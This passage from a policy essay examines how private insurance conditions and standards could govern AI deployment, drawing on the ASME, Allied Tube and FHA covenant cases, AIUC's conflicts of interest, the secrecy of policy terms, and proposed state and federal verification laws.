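ASME told Hydrolevel in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the original question. James disclosed this in testimony to a Senate subcommittee the next year. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

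McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. An appeals court found the $7.5 million judgment excessive and ordered a new calculation. The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five justices held that a standard-setting body is responsible when its officials misuse the authority it appears to give them, partly because only the body can take systematic steps to prevent such misuse. Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code, and that one dishonest answer could now cripple a nonprofit organisation.

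The trick was part of a wider plan. In a 1973 internal memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because he was skilled at influencing code-writing bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and credited this strategy with helping the company win more than 70% of the market.

ASME later began publishing its written answers to questions about its codes, and in a few cases the review led it to correct a technical mistake. Vendors and insurers could copy this inexpensive safeguard. If an underwriter told one shop that a chatbot filter did not satisfy a condition, publishing that answer would let the filter's maker challenge it.

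### Packing the vote on the electrical code

In 1980 steel companies used a much cruder method to influence the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Indian Head asked the NFPA to also approve the plastic conduit it made. An NFPA expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to a members' vote at the annual meeting.

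Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The steel interests spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have passed by 390 to 164, assuming they all voted.

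Indian Head sued. The jury found that Allied had followed the NFPA's rules and had acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was dangerous. That concern had a scientific basis, because the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process, and it set Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold Allied's liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

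The case is more useful as a warning because the fire risk was real. A company that wants to exclude a competitor will usually have a plausible safety argument, and an insurer that relies on the code may be unable to tell whether experts settled a question or a company paid people to join and vote its way. The same could happen with AI if insurers required filters that met a private standard. A large filter company could recruit members to vote down a cheaper rival, perhaps without the insurers ever noticing, and every insured deployer would have to buy the approved product.

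The injured company won in both lawsuits, but slowly. Hydrolevel waited eleven years from the letter to the Supreme Court's decision, and Indian Head waited eight from the vote. AI vendors replace their models several times a year, so a company with a wrongly excluded filter would probably be out of business before a court could help it.

### Racial restrictions in mortgage insurance

An insurer can also write terms that harm people outside the contract. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency founded in 1934, insures lenders against losses when homebuyers stop paying their mortgages. Its staff rated each property and its location before agreeing to insure a loan.

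The Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* (1938) told valuators to check whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived near a property and to predict whether they would move in. It claimed that a neighbourhood had to keep "the same social and racial classes" to remain stable. These instructions were part of "Protection from Adverse Influences", which the manual described as one of the most important features in rating a location.

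The FHA turned these beliefs into conditions when a developer wanted to build on empty land. Most new subdivisions would not qualify for insurance until the developer met certain requirements, such as laying streets and recording covenants (deed restrictions) on every lot. The agency's underwriters wrote these requirements into the insurance commitment. One covenant the FHA recommended barred occupancy "except by the race for which they are intended".

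The manual only recommended racial covenants, but developers had a financial reason to follow it. They needed buyers who could borrow, and lenders preferred loans that the government insured. In *An American Dilemma*, his study of race relations, Myrdal (1944) wrote that developers usually followed the FHA's advice to get its backing. He thought the FHA had probably greatly increased the use of restrictive covenants, but he admitted that there was little firm evidence and called for a study. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Gordon goes further and argues that the guidelines "encouraged or mandated" racial covenants as a condition of insurance.

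The agency's advice had a wide reach because, according to *HOLC Maps*, a study of how lenders rated neighbourhoods, it insured more than a third of new housing construction in the United States by 1949. Developers could also get lists of covenants that met the agency's objectives. *FHA Inspection Letter With Approval and Further Suggestions*, an account of one developer's papers, describes such lists, including one attached to an FHA inspection report. The account notes that the FHA's public circular on subdivisions did not mention race.

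Racial covenants predate the FHA. *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination* (Sood and Ehrman-Solberg, 2026) studies Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis. Developers there wrote covenants from 1910 onwards and advertised them to buyers. The National Association of Real Estate Boards encouraged covenants from 1924, ten years before the FHA was created. Myrdal saw the FHA as taking over a policy of segregation from banks, mortgage companies and estate agents.

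Sood and Ehrman-Solberg also estimated the damage done by racial covenants. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could no longer enforce the covenants, though writing them stayed legal until 1968. Developers had often added covenants years before building the houses, so some neighbourhoods with covenants were built just before the ruling and similar ones just after it. The researchers compared the two groups to separate the effect of enforceable covenants from other differences between places with and without covenants. They estimate that enforceable covenants account for 6% to 24% of the segregation between neighbourhoods from 1980 to 2020 and raised house prices by 3.1% to 4.4% in this century.

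These figures measure the effect of covenants that neighbours could enforce in court. They don't show how many covenants developers would have written without the FHA, so the share of the harm caused by the insurance condition is unknown.

The FHA defended its rule as a judgement about risk, because it believed that racial change lowered house prices and left lenders with bad loans. Gordon calls this theory economically and historically flawed. An insurer with this much of the market could also make its theory look true. If the FHA refused to insure loans in a mixed neighbourhood, fewer buyers could get a mortgage there, and prices would fall regardless of who lived there. The agency's valuators would then see the decline they had predicted.

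No American insurer could openly write such a racial condition today. But an AI insurer could unintentionally make a similar mistake by treating a group of users as risky on thin evidence and requiring deployers to exclude them.

### One company with several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests and certifies AI agents against it, and arranges the insurance. Each role could influence the others. The company might make a test easier to pass so that it wins more insurance customers, or require a test that only it can run. After an accident, it would also have to judge whether its own test had missed the fault.

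In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, an article for *Fortune* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, defends the company by arguing that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". As Weil argues, a lenient insurer later has to pay the claims. Kvist compares AIUC to the bodies that crash-test cars: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies."

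The defence depends on how much AIUC pays when a certified agent causes harm. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC's exposure comes through commission on an insurance company's policies and contingent commission, a bonus that typically depends on claims staying low. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it may have reason to be critical. If its description is right, AIUC loses a bonus when its standard is lax, while the insurance company, or carrier, pays the claims.

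As a hypothetical example, suppose AIUC earns 15% of premiums, plus another 5% if claims stay below half of premiums. A strict standard attracts $10 million in premiums, while a lax one attracts $20 million but leads to far more claims. AIUC would earn at most $2 million under the strict standard and at least $3 million under the lax one.

| | Strict standard | Lax standard |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $10 million | $20 million |
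| Claims | $4 million | $14 million |
| AIUC's fixed commission | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| AIUC's bonus | $0.5 million | None |
| AIUC's total | $2 million | $3 million |
| Left for the carrier | $4 million | $3 million |

With these numbers, AIUC does better with the lax standard and the carrier does worse. The carrier would have reason to check the standard and could end the arrangement, which would cost AIUC all its commission. The incentive Kvist describes would still exist, but it would work through the carrier and only as fast as claims arrived. If AIUC had to pay a quarter of the claims itself, it would earn $1 million with the strict standard and lose $500,000 with the lax one.

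AIUC has some safeguards against its conflicts of interest. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether a company meets the standard. Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorised to do this, says it works only as an assessor and does no consulting. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional accreditation and must complete an observed audit to gain full accreditation. According to LRQA, a certification company that works with AIUC, AIUC also took advice on the standard from outsiders, including the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE, Stanford, MIT and more than 100 corporate risk managers.

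These safeguards protect the audit better than they protect the tests. The outside auditor relies on technical results that AIUC produces, and the company under review chooses and pays the auditor. The outside advisers could improve the text of the standard, but their advisory role doesn't let them veto AIUC's changes. The corporate risk managers also buy AI products, so they are likely to care more about data leaks than about a stranger defamed by an agent.

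Kvist's crash-test comparison suggests a different arrangement. American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so no one insurer controls the ratings. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar plan for AI, in which advisory bodies would write standards and accredit auditors, and insurers would be asked to take the standards into account. AIUC led the report, but its own business combines those jobs.

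### Harm that never becomes a claim

Even an insurer with no conflict of interest saves money only by preventing harm that would lead to a claim. In a hypothetical example, three deployers could each adopt a safeguard that costs $10,000 a year.

| Harm | Harm prevented per year | Share that reaches the insurer | Insurer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns from a shop chatbot's advice | $60,000 | 50% | $30,000 |
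| Older applicants whom a hiring tool rejects | $200,000 | 3% | $6,000 |
| Bad advice that costs 5,000 people $20 each | $100,000 | 0% | Nothing |

All three safeguards are worth far more to the public than they cost, but the insurer gains only from requiring the first. A safeguard lowers claims by more than it costs only if the share of the harm that reaches the insurer exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it prevents. For the hiring tool, that threshold is 5%, but only 3% of the harm reaches the insurer.

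Munich Re's guarantee for a mortgage-screening tool raises the same problem. In the earlier example, halving the tool's bad loans cut the lender's premium by about $300,000. Suppose the lender did this by making the tool stricter, which also raised the number of good applicants it turned away from 300 a year to 600. The lender might want a stricter tool even without insurance, so the insurer would not be causing the extra refusals, but the premium would give the lender no reason to avoid them. The rejected families would be in much the same position as those outside the FHA's contracts.

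Coverage conditions can also be stricter than the harm justifies. US copyright law lets a court award damages without proof of the owner's actual loss, so a claim can cost an insurer more than the owner lost. The insurer may then prefer a filter that blocks lawful quotations too, because readers don't sue over missing quotations.

Insurers may also care more about whether losses are predictable than whether they are low. O'Rourke, Binder and Su make this argument about American police departments in *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform*. If a department's misconduct costs about the same every year, an insurer can charge for it and still make a profit. An untested reform might reduce the harm, but the insurer can't price its effect.

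Their example is Culver City, California, where campaigners in 2020 wanted to halve the police budget and send unarmed workers to some emergency calls. The city's insurance broker warned that the plan could leave the city unable to get insurance. The council made some smaller changes, and the police budget rose by 6% the next year. Police reform faced plenty of other opposition, so the warning may not have decided the matter. But the broker argued against a change that voters were still debating, and had no claims data on its effects.

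An AI deployer could meet the same resistance. If the kitchenware shop replaced its chatbot with a new design that seemed safer but had no track record, its insurer might prefer the old one, whose mistakes it could already count.

### Who pays for the research

Much of the research on AI insurance comes from people with a stake in it. Three of Trout's co-authors on the coalition report also work at AIUC, including Kvist. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Only Trout endorses every claim in the report, according to its authorship note, so the long author list doesn't show agreement across the industry. AIUC also has links to Anthropic, whose customers may need its insurance. Kvist used to work there, and one of Anthropic's founders has invested in AIUC. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC had raised $40 million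 by September 2026.

The CSIS report had a different sponsor, Fathom, which developed the model of independent verification organizations. One of the report's four main recommendations is that governments license such organizations. A Fathom employee also co-wrote the coalition report, as did Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whose Senate testimony CSIS quotes to show that insurers act as regulators. The two reports are therefore not fully independent of each other where they agree.

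Funding is a reason to check an argument closely, though it doesn't make a recommendation wrong. CSIS calls insurance the only regulator that kept up with the speed of cyber technology, but in the same report it says that the cyber insurance market matured without ever building the means to verify customers' security, which is close to what the sceptics say. The second statement deserves more weight because it makes insurance look less effective. Trout's view that a broad insurance mandate would do little for public welfare also deserves extra weight, because AIUC would probably gain customers from such a mandate.

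The leading sceptics, Schwarcz and Wolff, are academics and don't sell AI insurance.

### Capture of public regulators

Public rules have the same weakness. The FHA, a government agency, adopted the prejudices of the industry it served. Because it backed a third of the market, its mistake had a wider effect than any single private insurer's could have had. Anyone who proposes to replace private conditions with public ones has to explain how the new regulator would avoid the same mistake.

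American antitrust law is tougher on companies that capture a private standard than on those that capture a public one. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court explained that companies can lobby a government for a rule that hurts their competitors without breaking antitrust law, even if their publicity campaign is deceptive. They have no such protection when they pack a private code body's meeting with supporters.

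The difference may be smaller for insurers. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, although boycotts and coercion remain illegal. Insurers that agreed on the wording of a condition might therefore have a defence against a lawsuit like Indian Head's, which a filter company could face if it rigged a standards vote.

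Antitrust law also protects only competition. Hydrolevel and Indian Head could sue because they had lost sales. A family kept out of a neighbourhood by a covenant had no such claim against the insurer, and neither would a person whom an AI condition leaves unprotected. The Supreme Court made racial covenants unenforceable, and Congress later outlawed them. People outside a private contract have no say in its terms, so they would normally have to seek such changes from a court or a legislature.

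Deployers usually have more freedom under a private scheme than under a statute, which they can't opt out of. The marketing agency can move to another vendor if Microsoft's list becomes unreasonable. But that freedom shrinks when every insurer relies on the same standard, as insurers largely did with the electrical code. Changing vendors also doesn't help the music publisher, because the agency is most likely to choose one that requires less.

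## Who can see the conditions

A lawyer for the music publisher could read Microsoft's conditions on the web in a few minutes, but would probably have to sue to find out what the marketing agency's insurer required.

| Terms | Who can normally read them | How outsiders learn of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' indemnity conditions | Anyone | Change logs, or by comparing old and new pages |
| Standard AI exclusions | State regulators, policyholders and, in many states, anyone who searches the filings | A new filing |
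| Surplus-lines policies | The insurer, the broker and the policyholder | Usually they don't |
| Application questions | Applicants and brokers | Occasionally, from a lawsuit |
| Scoring rules | The insurer, and sometimes a regulator | Usually they don't |
| Refused claims | The insurer or vendor and its customer | A lawsuit, or a public body that has to explain itself |

### Public pages with short notices

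Microsoft publishes a log of changes to its Product Terms, but the entries can be very brief. On August 1, 2026, Microsoft wrote only that it had "Clarified Covered Product language". SAMexpert read the new text to mean that, under the copyright promise, customers of a covered product with adjustable safety systems must follow the published safeguards even if they never change the default settings. A customer who thought the defaults were enough could not have learned this from the log entry alone.

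The log no longer covers some terms. From January 2026 the Product Terms included separate conditions for models made by xAI, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but in June Microsoft replaced them with a link to a documentation page. The log used to record and date changes to those conditions, but SAMexpert pointed out that Microsoft can now change them at any time without formal notice.

The list of required safeguards is on a similar page. The March 2026 version has a section on Copilot Studio. Under that section, a customer that connects an outside model loses cover for the model's output, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the safeguards there. An earlier copy of the page had no such section, so a customer relying on it could lose part of its cover by adding one outside model.

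Microsoft doesn't have to consult anyone before it makes these changes. But because the pages are public, a consultancy could catch June's unannounced deletion. Nobody outside the contract can check a private insurance policy for changes like this.

### Filed and unfiled policies

Many states let the public search insurers' filings online, which let a news outlet count the AI exclusions that regulators had approved. Verisk or the insurer drafts the wording privately, without input from the people a chatbot might injure.

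States exempt surplus-lines insurers from most filing requirements because these insurers cover risks that licensed insurers decline, which often need unusual policy wording. Many states also relax the filing rules for policies that licensed insurers sell to large companies.

Most specialist AI insurance is probably surplus lines, because it is new and hard to price, and because Lloyd's insurers, such as those behind Armilla's policies, sell most of their direct US business this way. Nobody seems to have published a count. Trout and colleagues recommend that the state regulators' national association and the Council of Lloyd's get insurers to report the number of AI policies in force, the premiums, and claims as a share of premiums, which suggests that these figures are not yet available.

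The public can therefore read many of the exclusions, but few of the policies that cover AI on conditions.

Insurers also keep their scoring rules private. They have some reason to, because applicants who knew how each answer affected their premium would be tempted to give the one that lowered it most. Outsiders know what Columbia Casualty asked Cottage Health because Columbia described the questions in its lawsuit. If the two had settled the dispute in arbitration, the questions would probably have stayed private.

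### What secrecy costs

A deployer that can't see how insurers apply their conditions can't tell whether a policy with a low premium is a good one. Suppose the shop expects $5,000 a year in claims and has two quotes. One policy costs $6,000, and its insurer refuses 5% of claims by value. The other costs $4,500, but its insurer demands monthly test reports and refuses 40% of claims by value because reports are missing. If the shop's records are no better than the average customer's, the first policy costs it $6,250 a year, including refused claims, and the second costs $6,500. But the shop can see only that the second premium is $1,500 lower. If other buyers choose the same way, the insurer that refuses more claims will take customers from the other.

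Secrecy also makes it hard for researchers to test whether a condition works. Trout admits that he and others on both sides of the debate over regulation by insurance have mostly accumulated examples. Researchers could measure the effect of Michigan's switch to private tank insurance because they knew when it happened and which stations it affected.

Suppose that requiring testing as a condition of coverage cuts the share of deployers that injure someone in a given year from 4% to 2%. A researcher who knew which deployers had the condition would need about 1,140 with it and 1,140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose instead that the researcher knows only which deployers are insured, and a quarter of those have the condition. If insurance has no other effect, 3.5% of insured deployers would injure someone, compared with 4%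 of uninsured deployers. The researcher would then need about 23,000 insured and 23,000 uninsured deployers, or 20 times as many.

If the customer burned by the exploding jar sued in a US federal court, the shop would have to give her any insurance policy that might pay the judgment. But a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has to decide whether to take her case before she sues, without knowing whether the shop broke a condition that could leave little money to collect. Even with the policy, she couldn't use the fact that the shop was insured to prove negligence, and it is uncertain how far a court would let her rely on a safeguard that the insurer required.

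### How lawyers keep findings from insurers

Secret conditions could still improve if insurers learned from each loss which safeguards had failed. In cyber insurance, lawyers often prevent insurers from learning this, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

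US law protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer, and also documents that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. After a cyberattack, the victim's lawyer hires the investigators so that their work counts as help with legal advice. Courts don't always accept this argument, so many lawyers also limit what the investigators write down. Some tell them not to recommend improvements, and lawyers increasingly ask them not to write a final report. One investigator described a rule never to comment on a client's security, especially in writing, even if the client had not turned on multi-factor authentication. An insurer that requires multi-factor authentication would need that fact to enforce the condition or to find out whether it prevents attacks.

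Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never received written findings. They usually got a phone call, which one insurer compared to a game of telephone. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take copies or photographs.

Insurers put up with this partly because they also pay for any lawsuit, and a report that reached a claimant could cost them money. They also feared losing customers if they demanded reports. Some lawyers held documents back because an insurer could use them to refuse the claim or raise the premium. One underwriter, who overhauled a ransomware model after the losses of 2020, said the changes came from personal understanding and "not from real data".

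The interviews took place in late 2021 and early 2022, when the practice was already changing. One insurer had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over all vendors' reports. Another, outside the United States, refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and the victim's lawyer gave in. The interviews show that the secrecy was common, but not how much better the insurers' conditions would have been without it. Some insurers also admitted they wouldn't know what to do with a forensic report.

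The secrecy may not help the attacked companies much either, since most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit and judges often order companies to hand over the findings anyway. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that the practice lasts partly because it keeps specialist law firms in charge of the response.

The payment card industry dealt with the problem by contract, requiring a certified investigator to examine a company after a breach of card data and share the report with the industry's standards council. After hackers stole card data from Target in 2013, the retailer accepted that claimants could get this report, and its lawyers ran a second, confidential investigation in parallel.

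An AI insurer could write a similar condition, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. For the burned customer's claim, the report might record which model gave the advice, when the shop last tested the chatbot, and whether the test covered heating sealed containers. The shop might resist if the answers could cost it the payout. One cyber insurer tried to avoid that problem by waiting until it had paid its customers to ask what had gone wrong. They still said little, and the insurer declined to renew some of their policies.

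American anesthesiologists had more success with finished cases. Their Closed Claims Project, which began in the 1980s, studied malpractice claims that insurers had closed. According to Trout and colleagues, it turned the pooled data into best practices that helped sharply reduce deaths, and insurance became easier to get. But the anesthesiologists could draw on medical records, which hospitals keep whether or not anyone sues. A condition requiring deployers to keep logs could give AI insurers similar records.

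Schwarcz and colleagues propose two changes to the law. Investigators' work would be confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired them, so they could speak frankly to the victim. In exchange, the victim would have to disclose a standard set of facts about the attack, which regulators and claimants could use. A similar rule for AI would let the shop's investigator write "nobody tested this chatbot after May" in a private report, while the date of the last test would go into the public record.

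### Private codes that become law

Some conditions refer to a standard that another organisation wrote and sells. A deployer then has to buy the standard to find out what its policy requires, and so does anyone who wants to check on the deployer.

American courts have made it easier to read private codes that governments adopt. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit, posted technical standards online without permission. In 2013 several standards bodies, including the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) and the National Fire Protection Association, sued it for copyright infringement. According to a summary by the U.S. Copyright Office (2023), the trial court reviewed the standards one by one and found that posting a standard was fair use if a law had incorporated it and infringement if not. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in 2023 that the nonprofit could post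 the incorporated standards.

In April 2026 another federal appeals court extended this reasoning to a company. UpCodes, a for-profit startup, lets users read building codes free and charges for extra tools. ASTM asked the courts to order UpCodes to take down ten standards that are part of the 2018 International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places have adopted as law. The appeals court refused because it thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use, according to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The ruling was preliminary, and the judges said they lacked evidence on how much money ASTM would lose.

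That money pays for new standards, so losing it could affect safety. The Mass Law Blog argued that the 2023 decision had underestimated the cost to standards bodies. The UpCodes judges accepted that the public could suffer if ASTM lost so much that it stopped updating its standards. But ASTM has already updated nine of the ten standards, and UpCodes displays only the older versions that are still law. Builders who want the latest advice therefore still have a reason to buy from ASTM.

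These rulings don't help someone who wants to read a standard that only an insurer requires, because putting a standard in a private contract doesn't make it law. AIUC has made the text of AIUC-1 public, but another body could charge for its standard or limit who sees it. Insurers could avoid this problem by funding the standards they rely on, as American car insurers do with crash tests.

### The case for confidentiality

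Companies tell insurers things they would not publish. When a shop admits on its application that nobody has tested its chatbot, the insurer can help. If the shop expected customers and rivals to read the answer, it might lie or not apply.

Details of safeguards can also help criminals. Suppose a shop's refund agent pays up to $50 without human review. A fraudster who knew the limit could make 20 claims of $49 and collect $980. The shop could stop this by also limiting the number of refunds per customer, but it would be foolish to publish either limit.

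Insurers have a commercial reason for secrecy too. Suppose an insurer spends $500,000 to learn which chatbot tests predict claims. If every rival can copy the result the next day, the insurer gains little, so it may not do the research. This reason is weaker for AI than for most risks. Trout and colleagues expect insurers' private AI data to lose its value quickly because the technology changes fast. An insurer would therefore lose little by publishing a finding after a year, although the finding would be less useful to everyone else by then.

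These are all good reasons to hide one company's answers, settings and test results, but much weaker reasons to hide a condition that an insurer puts in hundreds of policies. An insurer could announce that it requires a spending limit on refund agents without revealing any customer's limit.

### What aviation keeps secret

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

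The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. NASA took over the reports the next year because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of mistakes and hazards. Its analysts may call them with questions before removing names and other identifying details. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except where they involve accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA sends out safety alerts, publishes a monthly bulletin and lets anyone search the anonymous reports.

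CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to run something similar for AI, as do Trout and colleagues. CSIS calls its proposed database the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it.

Aviation's reporting system is a precedent for keeping secret who made a mistake, but not the mistake itself or the remedy. A similar system for AI would be harder to run, because pilots have a personal reason to report. They fly the same routes as everyone else, and a report can spare them a penalty. A shop assistant who notices bad advice in a transcript gains nothing by telling NIST, and may annoy their employer. An AI reporting system could offer a comparable reward if insurers promised not to use a report to refuse a claim. It would also need an independent body to collect the reports, because an insurer that saw them could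 still raise the premium or decline to renew.

AI incident reports would also be harder to anonymise. Thousands of flights look alike once NASA removes the airline's name, but many readers would recognise the airline in an anonymous report about a chatbot that invented a refund policy.

Voluntary reports can't measure how often something happens. If reports about one type of chatbot doubled, that type might have become more dangerous, or more people might have heard of the reporting system. The reports could suggest a new condition, but they couldn't show whether an existing condition reduced harm.

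### What a useful disclosure would contain

For each condition, an insurer could publish four things: the wording, the reason for it, the share of policies that contain it, and the number of claims the insurer refused because of it. None of them identifies a customer. Here is what an invented insurer with 2,000 AI policies might publish about the copyright filter:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The filter must block matching text in every writing tool, from January 1 |
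| Reason | In the insurer's tests, blocking stopped 80 of 100 copied passages |
| Share of policies | 1,500 of 2,000 |
| Refused claims | 4 refused, out of 6 in which the insurer found the filter off and 40 copyright claims in all |

The marketing agency could compare these terms with another insurer's before buying a policy. The maker of a rival filter could try to beat 80 out of 100 and ask the insurer to accept its product. A researcher would still need to know which deployers' policies included the condition, but an insurer could share that under a confidentiality agreement.

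An insurer's reason for a condition might be the most revealing detail. An insurer that required the kitchenware shop to delete its transcripts after 30 days would have to explain why. It would probably cite customers' privacy, which can be a good reason, without mentioning that deletion also keeps evidence from claimants. A regulator could then ask why the insurer hadn't required the shop to remove customers' names instead.

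The refusals would help the agency judge whether the insurer enforced its conditions. In the earlier example, running the filter was worth the cost only if the chance of losing the payout was above one in three. Four refusals out of six looks well above that, but the insurer may have missed other claims in which the filter was off. If it found only half of them, the true figure would be 4 out of 12, or one in three. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of paid claims to estimate how many the insurer had missed.

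Six claims are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if the insurer had found every breach, four refusals out of six would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Regulators would need to combine the figures from many insurers, which would also make it harder to identify any one customer. The count should include claims that the insurer settled for less because of a breach. Otherwise an insurer could report no refusals while paying a tenth of what customers claimed.

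Surplus-lines insurers would have to take part, since they probably sell most of the policies with AI conditions. Some states, including California, New York and Texas, already have offices that process surplus-lines transactions and check that brokers follow the rules. These offices could collect a short form about AI conditions without having to approve policy wording.

Vendors would have less to publish because their standard conditions are already public. They would need to add only the reasons for those conditions, including their filters' catch rates, and how many requests for a legal defence they have refused.

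## Laws that would give private conditions public force

Publishing a coverage condition lets people judge it but doesn't require anyone to follow it. A legislature could give private conditions more force by rewarding companies that meet a private standard, requiring companies to buy insurance, or changing what insurers must put in their policies. It could also bypass insurers and vendors by imposing duties on deployers.

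### Benefits in court for verified systems

Most of the American proposals rely on licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), and several would give a company that passes an IVO's checks an advantage in lawsuits. Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must pay for oversight by government-licensed private regulators. Fathom, the sponsor of the CSIS report, turned a later version into model legislation.

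Connecticut has gone furthest. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that takes effect on October 1, 2027 and ends on March 31, 2031. It replaces one the state passed earlier in 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* had its first two committee hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' web page *House Bill 628*. The bill lapses unless the legislature passes it by the end of the 2025–26 session. California's Senate Bill 813 failed this year.

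In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they turned one part of it into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in January 2027.

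| Measure | Who licenses the verifier | Who sets the standard | Benefit for a verified company | How the company loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, section 47 | Department of Consumer Protection | The verifier proposes it and the department approves it | It can use its verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage | Reckless conduct, misleading the verifier, or skipping a required fix |
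| Ohio House Bill 628 | Attorney general | The verifier proposes it and the attorney general approves it | The court presumes that it is not liable for injury or property damage | Misconduct or a broken verification term, if that caused the injury |
| California Senate Bill 813 | Attorney general | The accredited private body | A shield from tort liability | The bill failed |
| Great American AI Act draft | Director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The verifier's plan, within federal rules | None in its verification rules | Does not apply |
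| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary of commerce | The verifier's plan, within federal rules | None for the developer | Does not apply |

#### What verification would be worth

Suppose the kitchenware shop's chatbot has passed a verifier's checks for dangerous advice, and the customer burned by the exploding jar sues. In Connecticut, the shop could show the jury its verification, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it. Courts already often let companies show that they followed an industry standard, so the benefit is modest. The shop could not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

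Connecticut's act also has an odd gap. It denies the special rule on evidence to a company that acted recklessly, misled its verifier or ignored a required fix, but read literally, it doesn't stop a judge from admitting that company's verification under the ordinary rules.

The pilot covers "artificial intelligence models", so it may not be open to a shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model, since the shop may have no model of its own to submit. But a verifier must reassess a model when its "deployment context" changes, which suggests that the legislators were thinking about applications too. The department will have to decide whether such shops are eligible.

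Ohio's bill expressly covers applications and the companies that deploy them, and its benefit is much larger. The burned customer would have to prove that the shop did something listed in the bill, such as acting recklessly, hiding a known risk or breaking a term of its verification, and that this caused her injury. She would have to prove both by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

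Suppose the shop stopped the monthly tests its verifier required, and the jury thinks there is a 65% chance that a test would have caught the advice. That would be enough to prove causation in an ordinary negligence case, but under Ohio's bill the plaintiff would probably lose.

Ordinary carelessness is on the list only if it breaks one of the verifier's terms. A verified shop could skip a $500 test that any careful shop would run and still keep its protection, as long as the verifier didn't require the test. The verifier's conditions would in effect replace the legal duty of care. Weil objects to liability shields in general because a shielded company needs only the safeguards that earn the shield, while the threat of lawsuits would give it reason to adopt any safeguard worth its cost.

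Ohio would also let a verifier change its requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the change. This would let standards keep up with the technology. But if a verifier loosened a test in January and the attorney general objected in June, companies that passed the weaker test would have had the presumption in the meantime.

Neither state's benefit would do much for the marketing agency. Both apply only to personal injury and property damage, which probably don't include copied song lyrics. A customer misled about a refund has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so verification wouldn't have helped Air Canada either.

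#### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire an IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

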